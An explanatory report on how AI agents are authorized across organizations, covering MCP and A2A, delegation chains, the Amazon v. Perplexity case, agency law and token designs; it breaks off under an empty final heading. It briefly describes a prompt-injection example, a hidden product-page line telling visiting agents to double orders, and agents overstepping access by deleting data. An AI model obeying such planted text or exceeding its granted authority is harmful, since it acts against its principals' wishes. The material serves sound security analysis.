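# Governing AI agents that act inside other organizations' systems

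## What changes when an agent works inside another organization's systems?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions with tools on behalf of a person or organization, called its principal. Many agents work only inside the company that runs them, where they search its files, write its code, and answer its staff. Others work in a system owned by a different organization, such as a supplier's order book or a messaging app, where two sets of rules apply at once. The home organization, which sends the agent, decides what the agent may do in its name, and the host organization, which owns the system, decides which of the agent's requests to honor. The policy boundary between them is the line where one organization's rules and controls stop applying and the other's begin. To govern such an agent, the two organizations have to settle whose permission it needs,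 how that permission crosses the boundary, and how either of them can limit or revoke it.

### How an agent reaches an outside system

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop. The language model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step, and the result goes back to the model as new input. This repeats until the task is done, whereas a chatbot that answers once has no such loop.

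The loop that makes an agent useful also makes its actions hard to predict. Ordinary purchasing software sends an order because somebody clicked a button. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards group, treats that click as a clear and auditable grant of intent. An agent may instead receive a long email thread with an instruction on top, and must infer from it both what the user wants and how far its own authority goes. Whoever wrote the emails then has some influence over what the agent does. In a prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in material the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, someone could hide a line in a product page that instructs any visiting agent to double the quantity it orders.

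Two open standards matter most for reaching outside systems. One, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects agents to tools, which are functions such as searching a catalogue or placing an order. The owner of a system runs a server that lists and describes its tools. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the agent's software sends the call, and the server runs the function and returns the result. In the version that the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) released on July 28, each request is self-contained and includes the tool's name, the inputs, and the name and version that the calling program gives for itself. Developers download the main MCP software kits close to half a billion times a month. South recounts that the original design had no authentication, and the maintainers now find that authorization takes most of developers' integration time.

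Agent2Agent (A2A) connects one agent to another. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) explains that an agent's operator publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what the agent can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and hand over tasks. Google launched A2A in April 2025. The first stable version, released in March 2026, added signed cards, so other agents can check cryptographically whose card they are reading. The caller gives up more control than in a tool call, which names one function and its inputs, because an agent that accepts a task works out the steps for itself.

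### Identity and permission

According to South, a service has to determine authorization, meaning whether this agent may take this action for this party now. Authentication establishes only who is asking, and with an agent it has to be done twice, once for the software and once for the person who delegated the task to it.

Inside a company, an identity provider is a service that vouches for who a user or agent is, so that the payroll and mail systems don't each have to keep their own passwords. Software that has proved its identity can then obtain a token, a digital credential that a system accepts as proof that the holder may do certain things. The token's scope is the set of actions it permits, which might include reading a catalogue but not ordering from it. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who gets hold of them.

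*Back to the Future* (2026), by two identity specialists at NIST, the US standards agency, describes poor security practices among early users of agents. People leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. They also commonly give agents their own passwords, so the records cannot show whether the person or the agent acted. The paper calls for each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. It also calls for least privilege, the old security rule that people and software should get only the access their task requires. The rule matters more for agents because an agent with broad access and a broad goal may try several ways to reach that goal, including some that nobody foresaw, and may delete a whole dataset in the process.

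Authority can also pass through several parties. A delegation chain is the ordered series of grants from a principal, through any intermediaries, to the agent that acts. The usual safeguard is attenuation, which means that each grant may narrow the authority but never widen it. For example, an agent authorized to spend $20,000 could authorize a helper agent to spend $5,000 of it, but not $25,000.

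Companies often don't share an identity provider. Some solve this through federation, in which they accept each other's statements about identity or authority under shared rules. To check a credential, a host still needs a trust anchor, typically a cryptographic key that it already has for the other organization. If the signature on a token matches the key, the host knows that the holder of that key issued the token. But someone must first establish that the key belongs to the real company. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, concludes that no mechanism can remove this first step, though two companies that deal with each other repeatedly need to take it only once.

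### Three companies and one order

Suppose manufacturer A has a purchasing agent that orders parts through supplier B's system. B's system then engages freight company C's agent to arrange delivery. A's mandate allows its agent to spend up to $20,000 an order and $60,000 a week. B allows outside agents to place orders of up to $10,000 without human approval. C needs only an address and a date.

An order for $9,000 passes both companies' checks. An order for $14,000 is within A's mandate but above B's limit, so B's system holds it until a person approves. It isn't obvious who that person should be, because B's sales clerk knows whether B can fill the order and whether A pays its bills, but only someone at A knows whether A wants the parts. B also can't make itself safe by asking for approval more often, because, as the NIST specialists warn, people who face too many requests start to click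 "allow" without reading.

If the agent places seven orders of $9,000 in one week, each is under B's limit and under A's limit for a single order, but the seventh brings the total to $63,000 and breaks A's weekly cap. B has no reason to notice. It may not know about the cap, and even if it did, its own count would prove little because A's agent could have bought from other suppliers that week. C is even less able to notice, because the address and date it sees look the same whether or not anyone at A authorized the purchase.

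If A, B and C were departments of one company, a single administrator could compare the $20,000 and $10,000 limits and decide which was right. No one has that authority across three firms. The lower limit applies because both companies must agree to an order, but this is a by-product of two policies written separately. If B raised its threshold to $25,000, every order that A permits would go through without human review, and A might not find out. Reid and colleagues grade deployments by how much governance the parties share, from a single owner down to none. They find that at each step down, the home organization itself holds fewer of the necessary controls.

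The single company would also have one log. Here, A's records show that its agent chose a part and sent a request, B's show an order under A's credentials and a freight booking, and C's show a pickup. If the crate ends up in the wrong city, an investigator needs all three sets of records, but A may not even know that C was involved. According to Reid and colleagues, such records are not linked unless the organizations have built a way to link them.

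Within a single company, an administrator can disable an account to stop whatever depends on it. This can be harder between companies, as a case from Reid and colleagues shows. A buyer authorizes its procurement agent to spend $20,000, and the agent negotiates with a seller's agent over several days. During the negotiation, the buyer's staff realize they meant $10,000 and correct the limit in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the corrected limit. The bug is entirely the buyer's. Within one company, a manager could cancel the order and fix the software. Here, the seller is a separate company with a commitment that it may already be acting on, so the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. A third company in the chain makes the problem worse. Company A can halt its own agent, but it can't control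 company B's booking with company C, or a truck that has already left.

Last, a single company can give each permission one meaning, but separate companies may read the same term differently. A's "$20,000 an order" might include freight and tax while B's "$10,000 an order" covers the goods alone. B might pass C a date that one of them reads as the day of collection and the other as the day of delivery. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples of such fields. They call the result a silent failure, because each agent acts correctly on its own reading and neither system reports an error. A common message format can require that the date field hold a date, but it can't ensure that both companies mean the same thing by it.

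### What the host has to decide

B has to decide about every request as it comes in. Reece, whose text is an individual working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, splits that decision into separate questions. For B they come to this:

1. Which agent is acting? It might be A's purchasing agent, or another program with a copy of its token.
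2. What authority does it hold? B needs to know that the agent may place orders, and up to what amount.
3. Who granted that authority, and through how many intermediaries did it pass? A's purchasing agent may have handed the job to a helper.
4. For which principal is it ultimately acting? B has many customers, and the order must go to A's account.
5. Can B answer all of this without contacting A at that moment?

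The fourth question covers both whether the agent may take this kind of action and whether its principal has a right to the particular thing being acted on. If B checks only the first, someone could induce A's agent, which may amend orders, to amend a different customer's order. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks authority gets it to use its own authority on their behalf. B could avoid this problem by letting the agent do whatever A's purchasing manager can do, but then anyone who took control of the agent would have all of the manager's powers.

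On the fifth, Reece gives three reasons why a host should not have to call the home organization each time. The call takes time, makes B's order system depend on A's servers being up, and lets A see exactly when and where its agent is using its authority. Without the call, however, B decides using stored information, and A may have withdrawn the permission since B last updated that information. Reece regards the conflict between checking locally and learning of withdrawals promptly as a central difficulty.

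Reece claims that no widely deployed mechanism lets a host answer all these questions across organizations. The draft is meant to persuade a working group to take up the problem, and Reece maintains an implementation of the proposed requirements, so some skepticism may be warranted. However, South reached a milder version of the same view a year earlier, finding that OAuth 2.1, the standard framework by which a user lets one application act for them in another, serves agents well within a single administrative domain when the user is present. It may fall short when agents cross between domains or work on their own for long periods. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, likewise observes that a typical MCP deployment involves more than a simple interaction between a user and an application, and that its authorization relationships may span several organizations.

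Good answers to all five questions would still leave B exposed to some bad orders. Reece puts prompt injection outside the draft's scope, arguing that limits on authority restrict what an agent may do but cannot stop it from misusing authority it legitimately holds. If a doctored product page leads A's agent to order $9,000 of the wrong parts, the agent and its authority are both genuine, and the order is under every limit.

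### Where agents already cross the boundary

The chain from A to C is not yet common practice. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that they mainly used agents to help their own staff or to serve customers in narrow tasks with strict guardrails. Few organizations were deliberately connecting agents to one another.

Purchasing and freight come closest. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within parameters Walmart sets. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone also run AI negotiators at scale, and the agreed terms are binding. In freight, agents from HappyRobot negotiate rates with carriers and make bookings by phone and email for operators that include DHL, Ryder and Flexport. In both fields, people still handle much of the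 boundary problem. Reid and colleagues report that Pactum's agents negotiate with people at the suppliers, and HappyRobot's mostly with people at the carriers, so a salesperson who receives a strange offer can call the buyer and ask about it.

In China, some phone assistants can now act in WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, by sending instructions to WeChat's own agent. Cheng's *WeChat opens the door to phone-based AI agents, on its own terms* describes how phone makers first built assistants that read the screen and simulated taps to operate WeChat as its user would. WeChat blocked them. In June 2026 Tencent began to open a different route, over A2A. When a user asks the phone's assistant to call a friend, the assistant interprets the request and sends an instruction to WeChat's agent, and WeChat places the call and returns the result. Both the user and WeChat must authorize it. So far the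 feature covers only calls and messages. Caixin Global's *Tencent Opens WeChat to Handset Makers’ AI Assistants* (2026) reported that Honor's phones were the first to support it.

Shopping may be next. According to TechNode's *JD.com, Tencent reportedly team up on AI agent collaboration* (2026), the retailer JD.com has connected its agent to devices from Huawei, Oppo and Honor, so people can make shopping requests through the phone's assistant. This is nearly the purchase from B, but it is much easier to govern because JD.com delivers the goods through its own logistics network, which puts the retailer and the carrier under the same management.

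## Whose permission does the agent need?

Tencent requires both the user and WeChat to authorize a call, but that is a rule for its own app, and the law may require less. Three parties could claim authority over an agent: the user, who has an account with the host; the company that operates the agent; and the host, which owns the system. The user can let the agent spend their money and read their past orders. The operator decides what its software will do and for whom, but it has no rights in the host's system to grant. The host decides who may use its computers and on what terms.

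Manufacturer A runs its own purchasing agent, so it is both user and operator. In consumer shopping the three parties are usually separate, and a dispute there brought the question of whose permission an agent needs before a US appeals court. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls it a question of first impression, meaning that no earlier decision had settled it.

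### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2025 the AI startup Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon from inside the user's account. According to the opinion that later decided the appeal, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not permit the company's AI products in its store, and repeated this afterwards. The dispute centered on the user-agent string, a line of text by which a browser identifies itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to send a string that would have revealed that an agent was at work and let Amazon block it.

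Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it, according to the complaint as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The parties dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string. On October 31, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), told Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* to stop sending Comet's agents into the store.

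Amazon sued in November under two computer-access statutes. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding one's authorized access. A victim who loses at least $5,000 in a year can also sue. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes such access. Both statutes mainly target hacking, and Amazon described the Assistant in those terms. Amazon argued that a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

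On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can issue before trial if, among other conditions, the plaintiff will probably win. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains her reasoning that Amazon had not authorized the access and that it didn't matter whether Amazon's customers had. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) traces this reasoning to *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered a person's social networks in one place and, with users' consent, caused messages to be sent within Facebook. The court held that users' consent was no longer enough once Facebook had sent a cease-and-desist letter. The judges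 compared this to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe-deposit box and then arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can refuse to let that person in, even though the friend has given permission to open the box.

Chesney's order barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data those agents had obtained. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Chesney refused Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond against Perplexity's losses. But Chesney suspended the order for seven days, and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it during the appeal.

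On August 4 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction and sent the case back. McCarthy, who had called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents, thought the appeals court agreed (*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" in a filing covered by Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

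### Who "accesses" the store

The appeal depended on the meaning of "access". The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and Smith, writing for three judges, read "whoever" to mean a person, which in law includes a company but not software. The Assistant was therefore a tool, and the judges had to decide who was using it to enter Amazon's computers.

Their answer depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's machine, where it requests pages from Amazon and displays them. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges concluded that the user accesses the store with the Assistant's help, and that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to access by Perplexity. They distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court there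 had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused its analysis on authorization.

Two other points supported this reading. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve genuine ambiguity in it against liability. And if Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, its customers might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress had intended that. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, even though the CDAFA may define access more broadly.

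The judges decided only that Amazon would probably lose on the evidence so far. Rijo (2026) makes the ruling sound wider in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, writing that Amazon cannot rely on computer-crime statutes to keep out agents that run on a shopper's own machine. The judges left open whether a different record could show that Perplexity controls the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself. They also expressed no view on tort claims, and a footnote preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through terms of service with its users. Most important here, they did not decide whether a user's permission can override an owner's refusal, because they found no access by Perplexity and so never reached the question of authorization.

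Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can show that those servers did more than the judges understood, the finding on access could change.

Constantin also reports that Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the previous evening, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users saw a popup stating that access by an unauthorized agent violates the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials; Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords. Both of Amazon's moves rely more on contract than on hacking law. Amazon also didn't need a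 court's approval for the block, since nothing in the August ruling obliges it to serve an agent it can detect.

### Is the user's permission enough?

The argument that it is runs roughly as follows:

1. An account holder may shop in the store.
2. Someone who may do a thing may use a tool or a helper to do it.
3. The agent is a tool or helper that does what the account holder directs.
4. So the agent's visit is the account holder's visit, and needs no separate permission.

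Perplexity has described its agent in two ways that don't fit together well. In public, it presented the agent as a helper, complaining that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor" (quoted in Customer Experience Dive). In court, it presented the agent as a tool, like Safari filling in a customer's address at checkout. The tool argument is legally stronger, since a shop can clearly ban a customer's assistant. EFF, a digital-rights group whose brief the judges relied on, likewise argued that users, not Perplexity, operate Comet.

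The comparison with Safari is strained, though. Safari doesn't need instructions from Apple's servers on what to do next when it fills in an address, and Amazon pointed out that Perplexity itself had said the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper".

A more serious objection applies even if the agent is purely a tool. Users can pass on only the rights they have, which is the same principle as attenuation in a delegation chain. A museum can admit visitors but forbid tripods. If Amazon admits customers on the condition that they don't bring unauthorized agents, a customer never had a right to bring one. A defender of Perplexity could reply that a company's terms shouldn't determine who commits a crime, and the judges had a similar worry. That is a good reason to keep such disputes out of hacking law, but the customer may still have broken the contract.

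### Must the owner also agree?

Amazon's position can be set out in the same way:

1. The owner pays for the system and bears part of the risk if an agent misbehaves in it.
2. The owner admitted the user on terms.
3. Whoever carries those costs and risks may set conditions of entry, including conditions on the software that users bring.
4. So the agent needs the owner's consent as well as the user's.

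Amazon also argues that other intermediaries respect businesses' decisions about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants and online travel agencies do with airlines.

The claim about costs and risks is the weak point on the evidence in this case. Chesney accepted that Amazon had spent well over $5,000 responding to Comet, but the examples in the order were staff hours spent on tools to detect and block it. Those hours are little evidence of what it would cost to let the agent in. On security, Smith noted that only one of the risks in the declaration by Amazon's expert involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. Another host might have much better evidence, such as a supplier whose stock system slows down under thousands of automated queries.

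The strongest objection is that an owner could use its right of refusal to shut out competitors. Amazon has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested a feature, "Buy For Me," that buys from other companies' websites. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that Amazon also restricted AI bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in August 2025, and that its chief executive later spoke of conversations with possible agent partners. Atkins (2026) reported in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* that Perplexity told the court Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads. FindLaw notes that Amazon disputes this and cites a degraded shopping experience instead. But one of Amazon's complaints about Muse is that agents bypass the personalization on its pages, and that complaint is hard to separate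 from its interest in what shoppers see.

Journalists and researchers are at risk as well as rivals. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) summarizes a brief, filed with the American Civil Liberties Union, warning that Amazon's reading of the computer-crime laws would chill public-interest journalism and research.

These objections suggest that an owner's right to refuse agents needs limits when the owner is dominant and sells a competing agent, but they don't show that owners have no such right. US antitrust law, however, seldom forces a company to deal with its rivals. One compromise would be to let owners require agents to identify themselves but not let owners exclude them for doing so. At present, the string that identifies an agent also lets the owner block it, so an operator that expects to be unwelcome has a reason not to identify its agent.

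### Dealings between businesses

Manufacturer A and supplier B would normally have a contract, and B's terms may specify who can log in, whether staff can share passwords, and whether customers can automate their orders. If the terms allow only A's employees to use the ordering system, A breaks them by giving its agent a buyer's password, even if A wants every order the agent places. If the terms were written without agents in mind, the two companies could reasonably disagree about what B agreed to.

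The Ninth Circuit's reasoning protects A less than it protected Perplexity, which won because someone else did the accessing. If an agent is a tool, then A is the one accessing B's system, because "whoever" includes companies. A can't make Perplexity's argument, so a claim by B would probably depend on whether A's access was authorized, which the judges didn't decide.

The technical setup may also differ, because many business agents run on a server and call the host's system directly. If a software vendor runs A's agent on its own machines, the vendor has A's permission but connects to B itself, which makes it look more like Power Ventures than Perplexity. If B told the vendor in writing to stop and the vendor continued, it could be liable under the CFAA. The judges' concern for consumer choice, and for shoppers who might become accomplices, would also matter less in a dispute between two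 companies with lawyers.

Still, a contract claim will usually suit B better than a hacking claim. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant with valid access to a database did not violate the CFAA by searching it for an improper purpose. By analogy, if A uses a valid login in a way that B's terms forbid, B's natural complaint is breach of contract.

### Who can consent for a company?

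A company gives permission through people, and not all of them have the authority to give it. Often an employee gives permission by clicking "allow" on a screen that lists what an outside application would be able to do. The click produces a token that gives the application access, whether or not the employee had the right to grant it. The breach at Vercel, a web-hosting company, began with an employee's consent. Identity providers commonly let an administrator turn off such approvals or hold them for review.

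However, control over accounts does not give an administrator the power to make contracts. The person who can let an agent read A's order database may lack the authority to accept B's terms of sale. A's purchasing director can accept those terms but may have no access to the database settings.

Agency law governs when one person's acts bind another. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US doctrine, distinguishes two kinds of authority:

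- **Actual authority** depends on what the company has conveyed to the person acting for it. A buyer has it if the buyer reasonably believes, from the company's words or conduct, that the company wants the buyer to make the deal.
- **Apparent authority** depends on what the outsider reasonably believes, and that belief has to trace back to something the company said or did. An employee can't create it simply by claiming to have it.

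The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, much as the Ninth Circuit treated the Assistant. So an AI agent is not an "agent" in this legal sense, and the doctrine applies most directly to the people who set it up.

Suppose a clerk at A connects an outside scheduling agent to A's systems and ticks a box that reads "I am authorized to act for my company". If A's policy reserves that decision for administrators and the clerk knows it, the clerk has no actual authority. The ticked box doesn't supply apparent authority either, because it is only the clerk's word. The agent's vendor could argue that A gave the clerk a work account and left employee approvals on. That might persuade a court if the agent reads only the clerk's calendar. The argument is much weaker if the agent reads everyone's mail, since a reasonable vendor would wonder whether a clerk could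 agree to that.

Apparent authority also affects the seven $9,000 orders that took A's agent past its weekly cap. A never authorized the seventh. But if A set up the agent, gave it credentials and had always paid for its orders, B could reasonably assume that A had authorized this one too, and A would probably have to honor it. If A had told B about the cap, B could not reasonably have ignored it. An undisclosed cap may therefore restrict the agent but still leave A liable to B for orders that exceed it.

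The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, recognizes contracts made by "electronic agents" even when nobody reviewed the terms. If organization A's AI purchasing agent clicks through organization B's revised conditions to finish an order, A may have accepted them.

### Which consents does the law require?

Under US law, the agent always needs the user's consent. Someone who uses software to enter someone else's account without permission from either the account holder or the site is doing what the hacking statutes were written to prevent. When the user is a company, the consent has to come from a person with actual or apparent authority. The operator's agreement is a matter between the operator and its customers. Meta's willingness to send Muse into Amazon's store gave Meta's users no right to use Muse there.

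Whether the law requires the owner's consent depends on the setup. The hacking statutes probably don't require it, at least in the Ninth Circuit, for an agent that works through a browser on a consumer's own machine, though the owner's terms may. An operator that connects its own servers to the owner's system probably needs consent once the owner has told it to stop. When one business's agent uses another business's system, the first business needs the second's consent if their contract restricts automated access. If the contract doesn't address automated access, the first business can argue that its existing login covers its agent.

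A would be unwise to depend on that argument. B can block the agent without going to court, and a short written amendment costs less than an outage in A's purchasing system. The amendment could name the agent, require it to identify itself, state its spending limits, and list the people at A who may change them. General law doesn't require A to have an administrator approve each new connection either, but if A makes this a rule and tells its suppliers, it will find it easier to disown what a clerk agreed to.

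## How is permission carried from one organization to another today?

Suppose A and B have signed such an amendment, and B has agreed to take orders from A's purchasing agent. B's order system can't read a contract, so each request must include something software can check, nearly always a token. The methods differ in which company issues the token, what B verifies, and what B has to know about A in advance.

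### An ordinary OAuth grant

In OAuth, an authorization server issues tokens, and other systems accept them. In the ordinary case B runs both:

1. The agent's software sends the buyer's browser to B's authorization server with a list of the scopes it wants, such as reading the catalogue and placing orders.
2. The buyer logs in to B and approves the list.
3. B's server sends the browser back to the agent's software with a short-lived code.
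4. The software trades the code for an access token.
5. The agent attaches the token to each request, and B's order system checks it.

B issues every credential here, so it only has to check its own token. It needs an account for the buyer and usually a registration for the agent's software, but it doesn't need a key from A.

A bears the drawbacks of this flow. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) point out in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* that it connects two applications directly, and the identity provider that people use to log in to both can't see the connection. If the buyer approves scopes that A's administrators would have refused, A may never find out. The token also omits A's $20,000 mandate unless B offers a scope for it. If the agent uses a helper for part of the job, the easiest option is to give the helper the same token, with all its permissions.

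### Exchanging one token for another

Token Exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in January 2020, lets software trade one token for another at an authorization server. Organization A's server might take the buyer's broad token and return one that covers only orders at organization B. The request includes a subject token, which identifies the person whose authority is being used, and may include an actor token, which identifies whoever is using that authority.

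The new token can use either impersonation or delegation. In impersonation, it names only the buyer, so B can't tell that an agent is involved. In delegation, it names the buyer as the subject and the agent as the actor. B's records can then show that an agent placed the order on the buyer's behalf, and B can apply its $10,000 limit to agents but not to people. If the agent passes the work to a helper, the helper becomes the current actor, and the token can list the agent as an earlier one. But under RFC 8693, earlier actors are listed for information only, and recipients must ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request.

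If B accepts a token from A's server directly, it checks A's signature, the expiry time and the intended recipient. B must already have A's key, which RFC 8693 leaves the two companies to arrange. Reece also finds that B can't verify that each step narrowed the authority or that the principal stayed the same. Suppose the helper should have a $5,000 limit, but a bug in A's server gives it a token for $15,000. The signature is valid, and nothing in the token shows what the limit was one step earlier, so B has to trust that A's server compared the limits correctly.

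This is tolerable within A, because A's own server handles every exchange and A bears the consequences of any mistake. It is less tolerable when different companies handle the steps.

### Chaining across two companies

Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, combine Token Exchange with another OAuth standard so that each company goes on issuing the tokens for its own systems. Their draft is close to being finished. In October 2026 it was in the queue for the RFC Editor, the last stop before the IETF publishes a standard. A's order would go like this:

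1. The agent finds the address of B's authorization server.
2. The agent gives A's authorization server a token it already holds and asks for a grant addressed to B.
3. A's server checks its own policy and returns a signed grant that identifies the buyer.
4. The agent presents the grant to B's authorization server.
5. B's server checks A's signature, checks that the grant is addressed to B, and matches the buyer to someone it knows. If it can't, it must refuse. Otherwise it applies B's policy and issues its own access token.
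6. The agent uses that token in B's order system.

B must already have A's public key and have decided that A may issue such grants. B's order system never has to interpret a token from A.

The grant is a bearer token, so a thief who copies it could trade it for access at B. Schwenkschuster and colleagues suggest that the grant be short-lived (60 seconds in their example) and single-use, and that B check which software is presenting it. They also advise B not to issue refresh tokens, which are longer-lived credentials for obtaining new access tokens, because the agent could use one to keep getting into B's system after A had ended its session. Without a refresh token, the agent has to go back to A when its grant runs out.

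Both authorization servers may rewrite what they pass on. A person who is "johndoe@a.example" at A may be "doe.john@b.example" at B, so one of the servers has to translate the identifier. A server may also leave out information for privacy. In one of the draft's examples, a bank tells a payment company the customer's transaction limit but not the type of account.

This is sensible between A and B, but it causes trouble at C. When B's system books freight, it repeats the procedure, and C receives a grant signed only by B. If the grant names A as the customer, C has only B's word that this is true and that A wanted anything shipped. B also can't simply forward A's grant to C. Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend that each grant name a single recipient, so that B can't present A's grant to someone else. That prevents one kind of abuse, but it leaves C without direct evidence from A.

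### Letting A's identity provider decide

The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, also known as Cross-App Access, is a more specific version of chaining. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens.) The grant is for companies with single sign-on, where staff use one company account to log in to many applications. In Parecki and colleagues' main example, a company's wiki needs to fetch material from its chat application. Different vendors run the two, but employees log in to both through the company's identity provider.

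The same could work for A if its buyers use their A accounts to log in to both B's ordering site and the purchasing agent's application. At login, A's identity provider gives the application a signed statement of who the buyer is. The application later sends this statement back to request a grant for B. The identity provider checks A's policy and either refuses or issues a grant that identifies the buyer, B's authorization server, and the application, using B's name for the application. B's server checks these details and either refuses access or issues its own access token, which may allow less access than the grant.

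The buyer doesn't see a consent screen, because A's administrators have already decided which applications may connect to B. This largely solves the problem of the clerk who clicks "allow" without authority, at least for connections made this way.

But B must already trust A's identity provider for logins, be able to match A's staff to accounts at B, and have registered the agent's application. A regular supplier might well have all of this in place. A freight company has little reason to let the staff of its customer's customer log in, so in practice the method would not extend beyond B.

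The draft by Parecki and colleagues suits people better than agents in two respects. Its grant starts from a user's login, so an agent that reorders parts at 3 a.m. may need a refresh token from the identity provider, which the draft permits but doesn't require. The grant has a field for an actor, but the draft leaves the rules for checking actors to later extensions. B learns which application is calling, but if that application runs fifty agents, B may not learn which agent it is. The draft is also less mature than the one on chaining, and was still with the OAuth working group as of its May 2026 revision.

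### Proving which software is calling

B may want stronger proof that the caller is A's agent. A workload identity system can provide it by giving each running program, or workload, a short-lived credential after checking where and how it is running. SPIFFE is a widely used set of standards for this. A's identity service could issue the purchasing agent a certificate, and the agent would prove to B that it holds the matching private key, so someone who copied only the certificate couldn't use it. B would need A's root key to check the certificate.

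The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) is writing standards for workloads that operate across several systems. Its architecture document was still a draft in July 2026. A certificate identifies the agent to B as A's purchasing agent, but it doesn't specify what the agent may buy or for whom. Reece wants the same working group to address that question.

### Credentials that carry their own limits

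A different family of designs puts the restrictions inside the credential, where the recipient can check them. The best known is the macaroon, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions, called caveats, but can't remove any.

The construction relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose B has a secret key *k* and makes a macaroon for A with a $10,000 limit. A's agent then adds a $5,000 limit for its helper:

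```
s0 = HMAC(k,  "account A")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "order at most $10,000")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "order at most $5,000")
```

B gives A the first two lines of text and the code s1. The agent gives the helper all three lines of text and s2, but not s1. When the helper places an order, B recomputes the codes from *k* and compares the last one with s2. If they match, B checks the order against every line.

The helper can't delete the $5,000 line because it would need s1, which it can't get from s2. It can add a line that reads "order at most $25,000", but this has no effect because B still enforces the $5,000 line. B can therefore check for itself that authority only narrowed along the way, and A's agent could add the limit without contacting anyone.

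B needs *k* to check a macaroon, but anyone with *k* can also make one. This is fine while B checks only its own macaroons. If B wanted C to check them as well, it would have to give C *k*, which would also let C forge them.

Public-key signatures avoid this problem, because the key that checks a signature can't create one. A signs a grant, for orders of up to $20,000, that includes the agent's public key. The agent signs a second grant, for up to $5,000, that includes the helper's public key. The helper signs its request and sends it to B with both grants. B uses A's public key to check the first grant, the agent's key from that grant to check the second, and the helper's key from the second to check the request. B also checks that the second limit is no higher than the first, so it would refuse if the agent had signed a grant for $25,000, even though the signature would be genuine. C could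 run the same checks with A's public key. Biscuit and UCAN are two open formats that use signatures in broadly this way.

None of this stops an agent from giving its full authority to each of several helpers. An agent with a limit of $20,000 an order could give ten helpers the same limit. Every chain would pass, and A could face $200,000 of orders. To prevent that, someone has to keep a running total, which is the same problem as the weekly cap that B couldn't see.

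### What B should be able to verify

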